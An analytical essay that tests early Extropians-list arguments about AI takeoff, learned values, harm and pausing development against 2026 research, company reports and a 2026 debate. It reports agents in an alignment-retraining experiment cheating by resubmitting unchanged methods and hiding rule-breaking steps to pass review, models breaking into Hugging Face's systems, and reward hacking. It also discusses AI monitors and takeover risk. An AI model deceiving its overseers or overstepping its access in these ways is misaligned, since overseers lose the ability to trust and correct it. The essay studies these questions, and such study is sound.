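Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Leitl thought that an AI working on its own design could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson and Finney doubted this, and Hibbard expected the AI's improvement to take years or decades.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses until it connects the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought no research at the time was making progress on this "grounding problem". He also thought a superintelligent machine might need more experience than a person before its judgment matured. Language models have since got remarkably far on text, which counts against his claim about grounding. Goertzel, in a message Hibbard quoted, predicted a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find it very reassuring.

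Economists have now made part of this dispute measurable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or computers. They credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement", but mostly avoid it because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. In their basic model, the answer depends on the product of three quantities.

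1. The return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into improving them, so they set this at 1.
2. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests, and put this at about 6.5. On that estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
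3. The effect of capability on research, meaning how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. They have almost no direct evidence for this one.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure using Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive, and the economists think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

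But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

Other evidence also suggests rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one test in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in September 2026 the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. Claude's share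 of the work does not measure how much faster AI improves.

The main reason to doubt runaway self-improvement is that research has bottlenecks. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. Hanson had said in 1998 that improvers take the easy gains first. If training an AI requires two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one, even making that step free would only halve the total cost. A similar bottleneck has appeared at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast AI improves.

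So far, Hanson also looks right that AI projects do not improve in isolation. Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that gained mostly by rewriting its own code, but today's developers need huge numbers of chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organizations make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even though no single organization is. This resembles Hanson's theory that growth happens in the largest group whose members can share what they learn, but progress across the whole field could still accelerate out of control.

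The cleanest test would be to hold a company's staff and computers fixed and see whether its progress sped up anyway. No company is likely to try this while its rivals expand. The next best evidence is how much each new model improves research, ideally measured in randomized trials, along with what companies spend on people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that the public gets such information almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Until better data exist, neither side can claim to have won. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

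### Values from training and correction

Goertzel and Hibbard wanted an AI to learn good values from people. Yudkowsky also expected his AI to learn from its programmers, but he warned that a machine could pass every test and still value the wrong thing. Leitl thought no values would survive a takeoff.

The most direct recent experiment tests a modest version of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to retrain other models that had ten kinds of bad behavior. These included lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

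For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them for up to 48 hours. Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on several tests. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues hid one further test from the agents to check whether the improvement was general.

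The top method beat the original model on this hidden test for all ten behaviors. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and improved almost every result in a separate audit of long, adversarial conversations. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over, a problem Yudkowsky had illustrated with the story of the army's tanks.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have looked good by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

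This is good evidence that training can change an AI's behavior in situations it was not trained on, and it favors Goertzel and Hibbard over anyone who thought correction was hopeless. It is much weaker evidence about lasting values. Most of the target models were small, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten behaviors. The experiment did not test whether the improvement would survive if a model redesigned itself. A model might also answer a test honestly either because it values honesty or because it has learned what testers reward.

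Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. In 2003, Hibbard proposed that once people had safe AIs, they could trust them to design smarter ones and check the safety of each other's designs. Chen and colleagues have built a small part of that plan, and the cheating shows how much the plan depends on the first AIs being trustworthy.

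A harder experiment would have a trained model train its successor, repeat this for many generations without human correction, and then give the last model tests that none of them had seen. If good behavior faded, that would justify Goertzel's worry about drift and make his hope of teaching durable values look much weaker. If it lasted, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that a mind able to fool the tests would behave well.

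### Harm without aggression

Goertzel argued in 2000 that AIs would have no built-in urge to kill because they would not evolve as predators and prey. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs need not hate anyone, but thought one could do great harm while pursuing some other goal.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

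The break-in counts against the broad claim that an AI without evolved aggression will be harmless, because nobody had bred the models as predators and they still broke into an outside company's systems. It was far less serious than the deaths Yudkowsky feared, and it does not show what the models were trying to achieve. The cheating in the experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence for his explanation. Some of those agents hid that they had broken a rule so that their method would pass review, which requires no hostility to anyone.

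A narrower claim, that such an AI won't seek power or violence for its own sake, still stands. The break-in is also an imperfect test of the broad claim, because language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of aggression. Goertzel did not have such models in mind in 2000, and in his 2025 reply he still put his hope in a different design and a good upbringing.

Researchers could learn more by giving agents harmless tasks that are faster to finish if the agent crosses a clear limit, and counting how often agents cross it. Companies already have some relevant records. Mint reported Anthropic's public statement that its monitors screened more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. It is not clear from this figure how many blocked decisions were dangerous or innocent mistakes, or how many bad ones got through.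 A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

### Safety work before the architecture

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins wanted to solve the goal problem before anyone could build a general AI. Halevy thought solving it would be easy compared with making the machine intelligent. Goertzel wanted experiments first. Legg thought that people without a concrete design would miss important things, and Hanson later advised waiting for the same reason.

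The 2001 design has little in common with the AI systems developed since. The seed AI would have had an explicit list of goals derived from its supergoal, so anyone who could read the list could in principle see why the AI had a particular goal. A language model has no such list. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until it predicts text well, then train it further to behave as they wish. Nobody can point to where its goals are stored, so a programmer in 2026 could not enter Friendliness as the supergoal.

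Yudkowsky seems to agree that the design did not survive. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of a debate that January, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers build "black boxes" whose workings they cannot inspect. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the same debate, says he had meant Friendly AI to start from a clean design, but the field went straight to black-box methods. He had become so pessimistic about the people involved that he doubted they would succeed even with a transparent system.

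Legg, Goertzel and Hanson were largely right about the engineering. Public tests for specific failures, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for harmful requests, appeared only once there were language models to test. Chen and colleagues could not have done their experiment in 2001, even with more forethought.

Yudkowsky's general warnings have held up better. He had warned that growing computer power would make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, including reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about this problem using the example of smiling faces. Even the crude counter meant to halt a program that was changing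 itself too fast resembles modern monitors that check an agent's actions before it carries them out.

Early work can be useful in this way only if people knew of it and would otherwise have noticed the problem later. Reward hacking is easy to see once a machine does it, so engineers might have found it without the work from 2001. A historian could partly answer the question by tracing where today's safety researchers got their questions and examining whether any current method would have been developed later without the lists. A complete answer is probably impossible, because nobody can observe how the last 25 years would have gone without them.

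### Slowing down without losing the lead

In 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that restrictions would stop careful developers first and let careless ones continue. Hibbard disagreed because illegal projects would have to hide. But in 2003 Hibbard called the possibility of unregulated AI in other countries "a disturbing problem", and he could only hope that non-democracies would keep disappearing and that richer democracies would develop AI first. Leitl had guessed that the use of force against AI projects would become an issue in two to three decades, and governments and companies began arguing seriously about restraint within that time.

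In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, with a way to verify compliance. It did not propose to stop on its own. That August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In late September it announced a wider pause, the Associated Press reported.

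These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while, but not that it can stop for long. A developer with a four-month lead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, but it would lose first place if it stopped for a year while its rivals carried on. The pauses also don't show what a pause achieves. Reuters reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The company called the figure conservative because it counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally. If developers stopped everything for a month, safety research would stop too, so a useful pause has to be selective.

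On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader industry slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia responded that companies would pace AI safely by themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed what the Associated Press described as a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

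Yudkowsky's old argument about who stops first fits this situation fairly well, since a voluntary arrangement binds only those who choose to keep it. He assumed that a law would have the same defect, but no government has yet tried a binding limit on the largest projects.

Physical obstacles may matter more than promises. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Careless developers need data centers as much as careful ones do, and data centers are hard to hide. However, residents object to data centers regardless of how safe the owner's AI is, and developers can build in another country.

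A real test would need several leading companies to pause together under inspection. Observers could then measure whether outsiders caught up and whether they were less careful.

### Four list members in 2026

More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, met online on 9 January 2026 to debate these questions. Vita-More, a futurist, hosted the discussion through her Human+ AI Project. Kurzweil opened the event and Peter Voss introduced it. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "longtime friends with different views" and told them not to expect consensus.

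Yudkowsky had moved furthest. In 1999 he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and now he wanted a worldwide halt. He had also changed his mind about uploads. He once told den Otter that he would trust the AI he was designing over any human, himself included. In 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he had some hope for a hundred "extremely paranoid" human uploads who would modify one of the group, watch the result and proceed carefully. He reasoned that many humans start out friendly, and that people can tell whether a human who is made smarter stays friendly. Leitl had sketched a similar plan in 2002, and Yudkowsky had attacked it.

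Yudkowsky also changed his position on the use of force. When Leitl threatened to destroy dangerous laboratories, Yudkowsky accused him of preparing to commit murder on a guess. He later described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centers of a country that built AI in defiance of them. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because a treaty between governments is different from one man's private judgment. The treaty is also an answer to his earlier question to Leitl about what could enforce a ban in the real world. Sandberg thought that treaties have more force than people suppose, but that AI will become harder to monitor as it gets smaller and more efficient.

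More's position had hardly changed. In 1999 he rejected total control, even for himself, and in 2026 he objected that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI. He also said that everyone alive is dying of old age, and that blocking a technology that might prevent this would itself lead to deaths. He asked why many AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, "none of which is friendly to you", would treat you much as a machine with one goal would. That answers the idea that variety alone makes AI safe, but it assumes that training will fail to make any of the goals friendly.

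Sandberg had moved partway toward Yudkowsky's position. He still preferred many imperfect defenses to one perfect one, as he had when he criticized the Sysop in 2001, but he conceded that such defenses eventually fail. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of failures, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three, but over a thousand failures the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Sandberg now accepted that some threats, such as nuclear weapons, need control from above, while computer viruses do not, and he placed AI somewhere in between.

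Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences that machines express, and wanted the two to get along by adapting to each other. Her project's page says Yudkowsky turns a possibility into an inevitability, which is also Goertzel's complaint, and announces a further discussion with Goertzel and Voss. The criticism is fair when applied to the claim that everyone will certainly die, but weaker when applied to the claim that the risk is too high to accept, because that claim doesn't require certainty.

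Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is mostly true of the four of them, since none wanted AI to replace humanity. But More's objection to a global authority is partly about values, since two people could agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about how much freedom to give up to reduce it.
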